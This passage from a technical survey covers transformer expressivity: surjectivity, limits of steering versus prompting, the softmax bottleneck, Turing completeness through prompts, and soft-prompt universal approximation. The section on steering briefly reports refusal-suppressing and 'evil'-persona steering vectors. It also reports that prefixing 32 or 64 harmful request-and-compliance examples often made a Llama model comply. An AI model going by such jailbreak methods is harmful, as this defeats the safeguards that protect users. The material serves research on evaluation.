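| Two-layer MLP by itself, with ReLU or GeLU activations | Not almost always |
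| Block that normalizes after adding (Post-LayerNorm) | No, because normalization limits the output's length |

With some weights, attention alone can't produce every sequence of outputs, because a position gives almost no attention to its own vector when that vector is long. Suppose the vectors are single numbers, the key and value weights are 1, and the query weight is −1. The first output equals the first input, so a first output of 0 requires a first input of 0. If the second input is $t$, the second output is then $t/(1+e^{t^2})$, which never exceeds 0.28. So no input produces the outputs 0 and 1. Small changes to the weights don't remove the problem, so the set of weights that fail has positive volume.

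A set of networks with positive volume can still be a tiny share of all possible networks. For the MLP, the proof uses networks in which all the weights leading to one output coordinate are positive. ReLU never returns a negative number, so that coordinate can't fall below a fixed value. If the signs were random, a coordinate with a thousand incoming weights would have all positive weights with probability about $10^{-301}$. The proof shows that an MLP isn't guaranteed to be able to produce every output, but it isn't evidence that trained MLPs can't.

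For retention, the proof uses the Brouwer degree, which counts an equation's solutions, each with a sign. In one dimension, a solution counts as +1 if the function is rising there and −1 if it is falling. The equation $x^3 - x = 0$ has the solutions −1, 0 and 1, where the function rises, falls and rises, so the degree is $1 - 1 + 1 = 1$. If the target on the right-hand side changes from 0 to 10, only one solution remains, and the function rises there, so the degree is still 1. As the target changes, solutions can appear or vanish only in pairs of opposite sign, unless they escape to infinity. Jiang and Haghtalab reduce retention to a map of a similar cubic form and show that for almost all weights no solutions escape, and that the degree is odd. The degree is therefore not zero, so every target has at least one solution.

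### Why surjectivity does not extend to prompting

The theorem assumes that someone can freely choose the input vector at every position. Jiang and Haghtalab tested it under that assumption on GPT-2, a 2019 language model. For each target sentence, they used gradient descent to find one input vector per token, from the first position to the last. The search took about 10 seconds per token. It succeeded for 20 sentences from 2025 New York Times articles, which can't have been in the training data, and for 25 strings of up to 50 random words.

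In this test, each token had its own input vector, and the experimenters read the whole sentence from the final layer in a single pass, so the model did not have to continue a text from its own output. The paper's abstract states that GPT-style transformers "admit inverse mappings for arbitrary outputs", but the main text says the theorems do not directly apply to attacks that use text prompts and step-by-step generation.

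The paper also proves that surjectivity fails in a simple version of step-by-step generation. Every block normalizes the inputs to its attention and MLP layers, which keeps the outputs of both within fixed limits. The final vector at any position is therefore within some constant distance $C$ of the input vector at that position, whatever the other positions contain. In this version of generation, the model's first final vector becomes its next input, so the second final vector must lie within $C$ of the first, and any pair of outputs further apart is unreachable. Real language models feed back the embedding of the chosen token instead, so the theorem describes a different process. But its bound also applies to ordinary prompts. If $E$ is the length of the longest input vector that any token can have, no text can produce a final vector longer than $E + C$.

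A similar limit applies to soft prompts. Putting freely chosen vectors in front of a fixed text leaves the input vector at the last position unchanged, so the final vector there stays within $C$ of that input vector. The surjectivity theorem applies only when that input vector can be chosen too.

### States that steering reaches and prompts do not

Researchers often compute a vector for activation steering by averaging a model's internal states over one set of prompts and subtracting the average over a contrasting set. Mishra and colleagues prove that, for almost all model weights, no other prompt produces the steered state at any position without steering.

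They adapt the injectivity proof of Nikolaou and colleagues by replacing the distance between two prompts' states with the distance between a steered state and a given unsteered one. They construct weights for which this distance is positive, so, as in the original proof, the weights that make it zero form a set of zero volume. There is one such set for each pair of prompts, and since there are only countably many pairs, the union of these sets also has zero volume.

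The proof assumes that the prompts in the contrasting sets don't all have the same length, and that neither set has a position at which all its prompts contain the same token. Taken literally, the second assumption fails for chat prompts, which normally all begin with the same formatting tokens, although Mishra and colleagues write that all practical sets meet both conditions. The theorem probably still holds. The part of the proof that compares states at two different tokens has a problem only if every prompt in one set ends in the first token and every prompt in the other set ends in the second. If all prompts in both sets end in the same formatting token, the two averages cancel in the constructed model, and the distance stays positive.

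Someone could also choose a steering vector to match another prompt's state. This is possible at a single position, where the required vector is the difference between the two states. But another theorem in the paper shows that, for almost all weights, the states differ again at the next position.

The researchers then looked for matching prompts in three instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used one steering vector that suppresses refusals and one that induces an "evil" persona, with ten test prompts for each. Their main tool was SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its hidden states. It tries vocabulary tokens at the first position until one produces the right state, then does the same for each later position. SipIt recovered the original prompts from unsteered states, but with steered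 states it failed at the first token for every model and prompt.

SipIt considers only prompts of the same length as the original, so this failure doesn't rule out longer ones. Mishra and colleagues also took the token with the closest state at each position. This usually gave back the original prompt, which the model answered as it does without steering.

One experiment with longer prompts placed up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before the test request. With 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model often complied, as it did under steering, but its hidden states were further from the steered states than with no examples. In another experiment, the prompt contained the steered answer and an instruction to copy it. The model copied it word for word, but its hidden states at those positions still did not match the steered ones.

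The copying test also shows that the theorem rules out identical internal states but not identical outputs. A figure caption in the paper reads "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt", but the copied answer is the same text that steering produced. The paper's practical advice is that evaluators should test steering and prompting separately. That advice depends only on a weaker claim, that successful steering does not prove a prompt could produce the same behavior.

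The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic. A computer that stores numbers with finite precision has only finitely many possible states, so an argument about zero volume proves nothing about them. Mishra and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments on a Llama model with weights rounded to four-bit integers (INT4), which can take only 16 values. SipIt failed in the same way, and the examples again brought the states no closer. This evidence comes from one small model and a limited search, and the researchers leave open when rounding could produce a match.

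The results also leave open whether a prompt can come close to a steered state without matching it, which matters more in practice than an exact match. For comparison, a random number on the number line is almost certainly not a fraction, because fractions are only countable, yet there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. Prompts of limited length can't get arbitrarily close to every state, but the theorem sets no minimum distance between them and a steered state.

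A near match can be enough to reproduce the output. Suppose token $a$'s logit exceeds every other token's by at least $\delta$ in the steered state, and a prompt produces a last-layer state at distance $\epsilon$ from the steered one. The difference between the logits of $a$ and another token $b$ changes by at most $\epsilon\|w_a - w_b\|$, where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the tokens' output weight vectors. If this is less than $\delta$ for every $b$, greedy decoding picks the same token. The large distances in the experiments suggest that the prompts tested were not near matches, but they don't rule out near matches among untested prompts.

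### How both theorems can hold

In the surjectivity theorem, inputs can vary continuously, while in the theorem about steering they must be text. For example, suppose a model has one-dimensional vectors and one of its blocks computes $x + \frac{1}{2}\sin x$. If $x$ can be any real number, the block can produce every real number. If the only tokens have the embeddings 0, 1 and 2, it can produce only 0, about 1.42 and about 2.45. It cannot produce 1, because that requires an input of about 0.68, which is not the embedding of any token.

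Longer prompts can produce more states in a real transformer, because attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the last position. But a finite vocabulary gives only countably many prompts, so text can produce only countably many states. These are scattered points in a space that freely chosen input vectors can cover completely. For almost all weights, each of these points comes from just one prompt.

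Adding a steering vector to a reachable point almost always gives a point that no text can produce. If the vector is long enough, the steered state is also more than $E + C$ from the origin, so no text can produce even a near match. The same argument applies to steering in an earlier layer, using only the blocks up to that layer. Whether near matches exist for steering vectors of moderate length is an open question.

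### What the output layer excludes

Even someone who can set the hidden state $h$ directly cannot produce some outputs. The output layer computes a logit for every token from the $d$ coordinates of $h$. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and 768 coordinates, so its logits always lie in a 768-dimensional subspace of a 50,257-dimensional space. The model therefore cannot produce most probability distributions over the next token, a limit known as the softmax bottleneck.

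In the toy model with the tokens a, b, c and d, the bottleneck takes the form of an equation. The logits of a, b and c always add up to zero, and the logit of d is zero, so at temperature 1 every hidden state satisfies

$$P(a)\,P(b)\,P(c) = P(d)^3$$

No hidden state produces a distribution that gives token a 97 percent and the other three tokens 1 percent each, because that would require 0.000097 to equal 0.000001.

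The bottleneck can also prevent a token from ever being the greedy choice, as it does with d in the toy model. This happens if its output vector lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. A vector in the hull is a weighted average of the others, so its logit is the same weighted average of their logits, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. (If the layer also adds a constant to each logit, a large constant can rescue such a token.)

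For example, suppose four tokens have the output vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Their convex hull is the square of points (x, y) with |x| + |y| ≤ 1. The table gives the results for three possible output vectors for a fifth token. The middle columns compare the fifth token's logit with the highest logit among the other four, first when the hidden state equals the fifth token's vector and then when it is (1, 1).

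| Fifth token's vector | State equal to its own vector | State (1, 1) | Can it be the greedy choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.6), outside the square | 0.72 against 0.6 | 1.2 against 1 | Yes |
| (0.9, 0.2), outside the square | 0.85 against 0.9 | 1.1 against 1 | Yes |
| (0.4, 0.4), inside the square | 0.32 against 0.4 | 0.8 against 1 | No |

Jiang and Haghtalab connect surjectivity with greedy decoding using the hidden state in the second column, which points along a token's own vector. They argue that if the token has the highest logit there, some input makes it the greedy output, and a longer state in the same direction brings its probability as close to 1 as desired. The token with vector (0.9, 0.2) fails this test but still has the highest logit at (1, 1), so the test is sufficient but not necessary. Their model of GPT ends with the last block, but GPT-2 normalizes the final vector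 once more before the output layer. This limits the vector's length and so keeps every token's probability below a bound less than 1.

In two dimensions, most tokens in a large vocabulary would have output vectors inside the convex hull, but this is much less likely in hundreds of dimensions. Suppose 50,000 output vectors each have 768 coordinates drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. A vector's inner product with itself is then about 768, while its largest inner product with any other vector is about 120. Nearly every token therefore gets the highest score when the hidden state points along its own vector. Trained vectors aren't random, so only inspecting real models can show whether the same holds for them.

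*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) credits Demeter and colleagues (2020) and Grivas and colleagues (2022) with discovering tokens that can never have the highest logit. Grivas and colleagues counted these tokens in trained models, but their count predates today's large models. Checking a model for such tokens once seemed to require its output weights, which companies usually keep secret. The 2024 paper shows that outsiders can reconstruct the subspace containing the logits by using the outputs a company sells access to, and that this is enough to identify the tokens.

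Each token that can be the greedy choice has its own region of hidden states where the model picks it. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* extends this division to strings of $n$ tokens, each with its own region. For more than one token, the regions have to lie in the space of all the vectors that represent the prompt, because the last vector alone does not determine what follows. The paper assumes that these vectors stay within a ball of fixed radius. The number of possible strings grows exponentially with $n$, so their regions become exponentially small, and the paper concludes that a transformer can't reach some strings once $n$ is large enough. A string can therefore be unreachable even if every token in it is the greedy choice for some hidden state.

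## Prompts as programs: one transformer that computes every computable function

A model that cannot produce every long string may still be able to carry out every calculation, since many calculations end in a short answer. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with the right prompts, a single transformer can compute every function that a computer program can. In their construction, the prompt is a program, and the model executes it by writing down each step.

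### Turing machines and the theorem

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol under the head, a fixed table determines what the machine writes, which way the head moves and which state comes next. A function is computable if some Turing machine halts with the right output on every input for which the function is defined. According to the Church–Turing thesis, the computable functions include every function that a mechanical step-by-step procedure can calculate.

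In 1936, Alan Turing showed that one machine can imitate all others if its tape contains a description of the machine to imitate. The theorem of Qiu and colleagues is the counterpart for prompts. It states that there are a finite alphabet, a finite transformer $\Gamma$ and two fixed translation steps, "tokenize" and "readout", with the following property. For every computable function $\varphi$ there is a prompt $\pi_\varphi$ such that, for every input $x$ on which $\varphi$ is defined,

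$$\text{readout}\big(\text{generate}_\Gamma(\pi_\varphi \cdot \text{tokenize}(x))\big) = \varphi(x)$$

Inputs and outputs are binary strings of any length. A single transformer computes every computable function, using a prompt that depends on the function but not on the input.

Earlier theorems were weaker because they allowed a different transformer for each Turing machine. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) traces many of them to a construction by Pérez and colleagues, in which every generated step records the machine's new state, the symbol it writes and the movement of its head. Applying such a theorem to a universal Turing machine would also produce a single promptable transformer. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this, but consider that transformer too cumbersome to write out, so they build a simpler one directly.

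If a program for a function exists, the theorem guarantees that some prompt makes $\Gamma$ compute that function, even if nobody knows the program. No general method can decide whether $\Gamma$ will ever stop on a given prompt.

### Machine code with 23 tokens

Turing machines can have any number of states and tapes, but all prompts have to use the same finite alphabet. Qiu and colleagues therefore designed a machine whose programs are lists of simple instructions, which they call a two-tape Post–Turing machine. Its tapes, A and B, extend without limit in both directions, and every cell contains 0 or 1, with 0 in all unused cells. These are the instructions for tape A:

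| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `AL`, `AR` | Move the head one cell left or right |
| `A0`, `A1` | Write 0 or 1 in the current cell |
| `A!` with a target $k$ | Jump to instruction $k$ if the current cell contains 0 |
| `A?` with a target $k$ | Jump to instruction $k$ if the current cell contains 1 |
| `#` | Halt |

Tape B has its own versions of all but the last. After a move, a write, or a jump whose condition fails, the machine continues with the next instruction in the list.

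A jump can have any target, so giving each target its own token would require an infinite alphabet. The prompt instead encodes the distance as repeated plus or minus signs followed by `@`. For example, `A? + + + @` jumps from instruction 1 to instruction 4 if the cell contains 1.

The digit 0 also stands for a blank cell, so with plain binary input the machine could not detect where the input ends. The tape therefore stores every 0 as 10 and every 1 as 11, which leaves 00 to mean blank.

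The alphabet has 23 tokens. Thirteen stand for instructions, three express distances, and two (written START and END below) mark the start and end of the prompt. Two record whether a jump's condition held (`=`) or failed (`/`). The last three are the digits 0 and 1 and a colon that introduces the output.

### A program from prompt to output

Suppose the function takes a single bit and flips it. The stored input occupies cells 0 and 1 of tape A, and cell 0 always contains 1, so the program only has to change cell 1. It needs six instructions, numbered from 0:

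- 0: `AR`
- 1: `A?` with target 4
- 2: `A1`
- 3: `#`
- 4: `A0`
- 5: `#`

The prompt is then

`START AR A? + + + @ A1 # A0 # END`

The tokenizer presents the input as if the machine had just written it on the tape. For the input 1, this gives

`AR AR AL A1 AL A1 = - - - - - - @`

The first six tokens move the head past the input's two cells and fill them from right to left. These six steps would also advance the machine to instruction 6, so the remaining tokens imitate a jump back to instruction 0. The transformer now generates the rest by greedy decoding:

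| Generated tokens | Meaning | Cells 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| `AR` | The head moves to cell 1 | 11 |
| `= + + + @` | Cell 1 contains 1, so the machine jumps to instruction 4 | 11 |
| `A0` | The machine writes 0 in cell 1 | 10 |
| `:` | Instruction 5 halts the machine, and the output begins | 10 |
| `0` | The pair 10 stands for 0 | 10 |
| `END` | Cells 2 and 3 are blank, so the output is complete | 10 |

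The readout step takes the digits between the colon and the end marker. For the input 0, the jump's condition fails, and the transformer generates `AR / A1 : 1 END`. (The paper's main text has the model record `#` when it halts, but the detailed construction produces the colon directly, as here.)

### How attention recovers the machine's state

The transformer has no tape, so before each new token it computes from the context where the simulated machine's heads are, what the cells under them contain and which instruction comes next.

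The position of head A is the number of `AR` tokens minus the number of `AL` tokens after the prompt's end marker. Call this difference $S$. Attention returns averages, so at token number $i$ it can provide only $S/i$. It can also provide $1/i$, by averaging a value that is 1 at the start marker and 0 everywhere else. Layer normalization, which in this construction scales a vector to length 1, then removes $i$:

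$$\left(\frac{S}{i},\ \frac{1}{i}\right) \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{(S,\ 1)}{\sqrt{S^2+1}}$$

Two tokens with the same head position now have the same pair, and the inner product of their pairs is 1. If the positions differ, the inner product is smaller.

To read a cell, the model uses these pairs as queries and keys to find a write at the same head position. In the example, it has to read cell 1 after the first generated token, which is token 27 of the whole text. At that token $S$ is 1, so the pair is (0.71, 0.71). The first `A1` in the input, token 16, has the same pair because the head was also at cell 1. The second `A1` came when the head was at cell 0, so its pair is (0, 1) and its inner product with the query is only 0.71. Attention therefore selects the first `A1`, and the model reads a 1. If several writes match, a small extra term in the score favors the latest. If none match, the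 model treats the cell as blank.

The number of the next instruction is also a running total. Each completed move or write, each failed jump and each plus sign adds 1, and each minus sign subtracts 1. After the jump in the example, the total is $6 - 6 + 1 + 3 = 4$. The model finds instruction 4 in the prompt by the same matching method and copies it.

### The cost in tokens and precision

If a two-tape Turing machine computes a function in $t(n)$ steps on inputs of length $n$, then $\Gamma$ needs $O(t(n))$ generated tokens, meaning at most a constant times $t(n)$ for long inputs. For machines with more tapes, the bound is $O(t(n)\log t(n))$. The extra factor comes from Hennie and Stearns's 1966 theorem that a two-tape machine can simulate a machine with more tapes with only a logarithmic slowdown.

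The constant depends on the function and can be large. Qiu and colleagues translate a two-tape machine with $K$ states, not counting the halting state, into a program of $27K+1$ instructions. With 100 states, the program has 2,701 instructions. The model writes out distances one sign at a time, so a single jump across the program can take about 2,700 tokens. The input takes another 10 to 12 tokens per bit.

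The transformer also needs more precision for longer computations, $O(\log(n+t(n)))$ bits, because the attention scores it must distinguish become very close in a long text. The paper puts the smallest difference at about $1/I^5$ for a text of $I$ tokens. (Two nearby writes to the same cell late in the text give a difference closer to $1/I^6$, but this only changes the constant in the bound.) For a million tokens, $1/I^5$ is $10^{-30}$, and representing a difference that small takes about 100 bits.

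### Why the model has to generate its steps

A transformer that answers immediately uses the same number of layers for every problem. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) cites earlier proofs that such a transformer can only solve problems in the class TC⁰. This class contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve when their gates can count how many inputs are on, and it excludes many computable functions.

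Generated tokens remove this limit because each new token can depend on the result of the previous ones. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that decides whether a text contains an even number of a's. The model generates one token for every two a's and accepts if the number of a's is exactly twice the number of generated tokens. No program in the restricted programming language that the paper uses to describe transformers can do this without generating intermediate tokens.

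Qiu and colleagues cite a result by Merrill and Sabharwal that if the number of extra tokens a transformer generates grows only with the logarithm of the input length, it can solve only problems that need a logarithmic amount of memory. Unless two standard complexity classes are equal, such a transformer cannot determine whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets.

### What the proof assumes

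Qiu and colleagues chose the weights by hand, so the theorem shows that some transformer is universal, not that any trained language model is. They leave open whether a transformer could learn to execute arbitrary programs.

The construction also replaces softmax attention with hardmax, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring position, or splits it evenly among positions that tie. Softmax always leaves some weight on every other position, so it would mix a cell's value with values from other positions. Some steps also rely on exact arithmetic. To test whether two numbers are equal, the transformer normalizes their difference, which turns any nonzero difference into 1 or −1. Standard implementations add a small constant to the divisor, so very small differences would stay small.

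Finally, the model must be able to generate text without limit and attend to all of it. *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025) describes a construction by Li and Wang that keeps the precision constant, provided the context window can grow with the memory the machine uses. For each step of the machine, the model generates a number of tokens proportional to that memory.

### Universality with softmax attention

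Jiang and colleagues prove that transformers with softmax attention are also Turing-complete if they can generate intermediate steps. Their construction simulates a counter machine, so it doesn't have to locate a tape head, and softmax attention is good at counting. A counter machine stores a few whole numbers and can only add to them, subtract from them and test whether they are zero, but it can compute everything that a Turing machine can.

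The theorem gives a separate transformer for each language, meaning each set of strings to accept. One such language is the set of all pairs of a program and an input that the program accepts. The theorem therefore gives a single softmax transformer that accepts the same inputs as any given Turing machine when the prompt contains that machine's program.

This transformer would be extremely slow. It first encodes the input in the length of the text by adding dummy tokens until the length, written in binary, matches the input. For an input of 20 letters, the text has to grow past two million tokens before the simulation begins.

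The proof also multiplies attention scores by the logarithm of the text's length, which standard attention does not do. Without this factor, a token whose score is 10 higher than every other token's gets about 22,000 times the weight of each, but that is only 2 percent of the total weight in a text of a million tokens. With the factor, a score advantage of $g$ multiplies the weight by $n^g$ in a text of $n$ tokens, so the token outweighs all the others combined when $g$ is greater than 1.

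Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, show what happens without the factor. For a fixed softmax transformer with $L$ layers, replacing any one token except the last changes the output scores by at most

$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n}$$

where $C$ depends only on the model. This shrinks to zero as the text grows. Suppose the chosen token has to beat all others by some fixed margin at every step. Then on long enough inputs, changing one digit of a sum has no effect on the generated text, although it changes the right answer. Such a model cannot do arithmetic on inputs of every length, even with unlimited precision. Hardmax attention escapes this result because it can put its full weight on one token in a text of any length.

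The margin restricts the theorem, since greedy decoding works with any lead, however small. It matters in practice because deployed models usually sample, and sampling often picks the wrong token when the scores are nearly tied. The same paper proves that a system which repeatedly calls finite-precision transformers and keeps its data in an external memory is Turing-complete.

Other constructions are limited to a smaller class of computations. *DeepThink* (2026) describes softmax models by Hu and colleagues that approximately run any algorithm from a finite library when the prompt specifies it. One has to choose the class of algorithms, the accuracy and the number of steps before constructing the model. In *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025), the prompt encodes the weights of a small neural network, which a fixed transformer imitates.

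### Universality proofs for trained models

A finite check can prove that a trained model is computationally universal. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) did this in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* using a Lag system, a very simple kind of computer that works on a string of symbols. At each step, it looks up the first two symbols in a table of rules, adds the one or two symbols that the rule prescribes to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. They built a Lag system with 2,027 rules that can imitate a universal Turing machine, then found a single system prompt with which gemini-1.5-pro-001 applied every rule correctly under greedy decoding.

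*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) did the same for Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct with a system of 1,857 rules. An automated search developed the prompt by trial and error, using the rules the model got wrong as feedback. The proof requires only that the model give the correct answer for each of the 1,857 rules, so it doesn't need hand-built weights or hardmax attention.

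But the check requires little of the model, and a lookup table with 1,857 entries would also pass it. In each call, the model receives only the system prompt and two symbols, while the decoding loop stores the string and moves along it. The researchers regard the loop as a generalization of ordinary decoding, and the two match when the whole text fits into the model's window. But their test uses a window of two symbols, while a chat model normally conditions on the entire conversation.

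The method is also slow. On a tape of $n$ cells, the 2024 construction takes $2n$ calls to the model to move the simulated tape head one cell left and about $n^3$ to move it one cell right. With 100 cells, that is 200 calls to move left and about 980,000 to move right. If the model made one random error per million calls, it would complete a single move to the right without error only about 38 percent of the time.

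Lewandowski and colleagues also tested networks with random weights. They kept the weights fixed and trained only a codebook that translates the Lag system's symbols into the network's inputs and its outputs back into symbols. Above a minimum size, which depended on the architecture, they found codebooks that let the untrained networks apply all 1,857 rules. They conclude that training makes an existing ability to compute accessible through natural language, which they call "programmability". Another reading is that a property shared by untrained networks is weak evidence of what a trained model can do for its users.

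They also argue that a prompt exists for any computable behavior, so failing to elicit such a behavior is in principle a failure of prompt engineering. Their proof supports this for behaviors encoded in the Lag system's 249 symbols and computed through their decoding loop, but it does not show that some prompt makes Llama behave like an arbitrary program in an ordinary conversation.

### How well trained models execute programs

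Experiments can test more directly whether a trained model follows a program in its context. *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could work out the results of short programs without loops. Llama-2-70B and CodeLlama-34b-Instruct already did much worse with ten instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B were more accurate, but also declined on programs of around 30 instructions. All the models had trouble with the logical operations "and" and "or", even though these are no harder for a computer than addition. These models are several generations old, so the results show how errors accumulated in early systems, not how current ones perform.

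A wrong answer to such a task could also come from missing knowledge or a bad plan. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) removes both possibilities by giving the model a dictionary of numbers and telling it at each turn which entries to add to a running sum. *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to the theorem by testing whether models can simulate a universal Turing machine step by step. Such tests can show how long a model executes instructions reliably, but no finite number of them can establish that it would do so at every length.

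A model trained on step-by-step solutions may still fail on problems longer than those it has seen. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, success depends heavily on how the steps are written, and extra tokens that mark positions in the input and in the steps can help. Jiang and colleagues prove that an idealized learning procedure finds a transformer that works at all lengths, once its training examples are long enough.

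They also trained small transformers from scratch on five arithmetic tasks, such as recognizing prime numbers, with inputs of up to 100 tokens. When a number $p$ was written as $p$ copies of a letter, accuracy stayed above 99 percent on inputs of up to 300 tokens. With binary numbers, models whose attention received information about the relative positions of tokens were right every time at all lengths. Models without this information scored between 64 and 95 percent on the lengths they had trained on and below 1 percent on longer inputs. The theory predicts this difference. All these models learned to execute fixed procedures, whereas a transformer programmed by prompts would have to execute programs it had never seen.

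## Soft prompts as universal approximators

A transformer that runs a program from its prompt has to generate many tokens before it answers, but soft prompts can avoid this. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proved that a single attention head with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function on a sphere in one pass, if the right vectors precede the input. Later work extended universality to attention layers with random weights. However, these proofs rely on vectors that are not the embeddings of ordinary tokens.

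### Approximation with fixed weights

The behavior here is a function $f$ that maps input vectors to output vectors. Let $g_P(x)$ be the model's output when the vectors $P$ precede the input $x$. The model is a universal approximator for a class of functions if, for every $f$ in the class and every $\epsilon > 0$, some $P$ satisfies

$$\sup_x \|f(x) - g_P(x)\| \le \epsilon$$

One $P$ must work for all inputs, and the weights must stay the same for every function and every $\epsilon$. Petrov's doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), stresses this last condition because an earlier proof by Wang and colleagues did not meet it. They divided the inputs and the functions into finite lists and built a transformer that stored the answer for every pair, so higher accuracy required a deeper network.

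Prompt tuning optimizes a soft prompt, whose vectors enter at the first layer. Prefix tuning also inserts freely chosen vectors at every later attention layer, where the model would otherwise compute them from the soft prompt. Soft prompts and text therefore can't produce any behavior that prefix tuning can't. In a model with one attention layer, prompt tuning and prefix tuning are the same.

A real-valued vector can carry far more information than a token. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a token from the vocabulary carries about 16 bits. A soft prompt vector has 768 coordinates, so at 16 bits per coordinate it holds 12,288 bits, as much as nearly 800 tokens.

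### One attention head as an interpolator

Petrov and colleagues start with continuous functions on the unit sphere $S^m$, the set of vectors of length 1 in $m+1$ dimensions. Their prefix consists of samples of the target function. Each prefix vector contains a control point $p_k$ on the sphere and the value $y_k = f(p_k)$ of the target there. The head's output is

$$g(x) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^N e^{\lambda \langle x, p_k\rangle}\, y_k}{\sum_{k=1}^N e^{\lambda \langle x, p_k\rangle}}$$

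On the sphere, the inner product $\langle x, p_k \rangle$ is the cosine of the angle between the input and the control point, so nearby control points get the largest weights. Without the restriction to the sphere, a long vector far from the input could get more weight than a short one close to it. The number $\lambda$ determines how quickly the weights fall with distance.

The proof builds this from ordinary attention by keeping the input, the control point and the value in separate coordinates, $3(m+1)$ in total. The prefix stores $\lambda p_k$ instead of $p_k$, so changing $\lambda$ changes only the prefix, not the model's weights.

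The proof has to control two main errors. The first arises because averaging over nearby points blurs the function. A larger $\lambda$ reduces the blur, and in the proof $\lambda$ grows like $1/\epsilon^4$. The second arises because the head averages over $N$ control points rather than over the whole sphere. As the weights get narrower, covering the sphere takes more points. The denominator adds little error because it is almost constant when the control points are evenly spread.

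For functions with a limit on how fast they change, and for $m \ge 8$, the proof gives a sufficient prefix length of

$$N = O\big(\epsilon^{-(4m^2+14m+10)}\big)$$

Even in the smallest case, $m = 8$, the exponent is 378, so halving the permitted error multiplies this bound by $2^{378}$, or about $10^{114}$. Petrov compares this with training a network's weights, where the number of parameters typically grows like $\epsilon^{-m}$, so halving the error when $m = 8$ multiplies that number by 256. He leaves open whether a better proof would close the gap.

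The construction only needs the input to attend to the prefix, so it does not conflict with an earlier result by the same researchers that a prefix cannot change how an attention head divides its attention among the input tokens.

### Two gaps for longer inputs

Petrov and colleagues first consider functions that apply the same map to each of $T$ inputs separately. To stop the inputs from attending to each other, they choose weights that give each pair of inputs the score $M\langle x_i, x_j\rangle$, where $M$ is a large negative number. This fails when two inputs point in opposite directions, because their inner product is negative and the score is therefore large and positive. The inputs then take almost all the attention away from the prefix. Setting $M$ to zero would fix this, because a long prefix outweighs a few inputs anyway.

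In the general case, every output can depend on every input. The proof uses a version of the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, which expresses functions of many variables using sums and functions of one variable. The model compresses the sequence into a single number and then computes each output from that number. This construction takes $T+2$ attention layers, and the thesis adds a variant with three.

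The step that compresses the sequence has a more serious gap. It applies a function $\psi$ from an interval to the Cantor set, which contains no interval. The thesis says $\psi$ is Lipschitz, meaning its steepness is limited, but a continuous function from an interval into the Cantor set must be constant. Since $\psi$ is not constant, it has to jump, and the output of an attention head, which varies continuously with its input, cannot approximate a jump arbitrarily closely. Older versions of the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem use continuous inner functions and could probably repair the argument, though the model would have to carry several numbers instead of one. The result for a single input does not depend on this step.

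### Random weights and the kernel average

Petrov and colleagues chose the weights by hand. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) showed that almost any weights would work. They studied one single-head softmax attention layer with simple input and output layers, drawing the weights from normal distributions and leaving them untrained.

Their proof uses a statistical method from 1964, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. Given samples $(x_i, y_i)$ of a function, it predicts the value at a new point by averaging the $y_i$, with more weight on nearby samples. In one dimension, with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth $h$, the estimate is

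$$K(x) = \frac{\sum_i e^{-(x-x_i)^2/2h^2}\,y_i}{\sum_i e^{-(x-x_i)^2/2h^2}}$$

Expanding the square in the exponent gives

$$-\frac{(x-x_i)^2}{2h^2} = -\frac{x^2}{2h^2} + \frac{x_i}{h^2}\,x - \frac{x_i^2}{2h^2}$$

The first term is the same for every sample, so it cancels between the numerator and the denominator. What remains is a linear function of $x$, and an attention layer can produce scores of this form. If the input layer represents $x$ as the vector $(x, 1, 0, \dots, 0)$, then a prompt vector $p$ gets the score $x\,(a\cdot p) + b \cdot p$ and contributes the value $c \cdot p$. The model's weights determine the vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$. To reproduce the estimator, the prompter solves three equations for each sample:

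$$a \cdot p_i = \frac{x_i}{h^2}, \qquad b\cdot p_i = -\frac{x_i^2}{2h^2} + \tau, \qquad c \cdot p_i = y_i$$

The input also attends to itself, which adds a term that the estimator lacks. Adding the shift $\tau$ to every prompt score counters this term by multiplying the prompt's weight relative to the input's by $e^\tau$.

The equations have a solution for any samples if $a$, $b$ and $c$ are linearly independent. Random weights satisfy this with probability one, since the set of weights that make these vectors dependent has zero volume. Inputs with $d_{\text{in}}$ coordinates give $d_{\text{in}}+2$ equations, so the prompt vectors need at least $d_{\text{in}}+2$ coordinates.

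### Three prompt vectors for the function |x|

Suppose the target is $f(x) = |x|$ between −1 and 1, with samples at −1, 0 and 1. Let $h = 1/2$ and $\tau = 5$, and let the model's weights give $a = (1, 2, 0)$, $b = (0, 1, -1)$ and $c = (1, 0, 1)$.

| Sample | Required $a\cdot p$, $b\cdot p$, $c \cdot p$ | Prompt vector |
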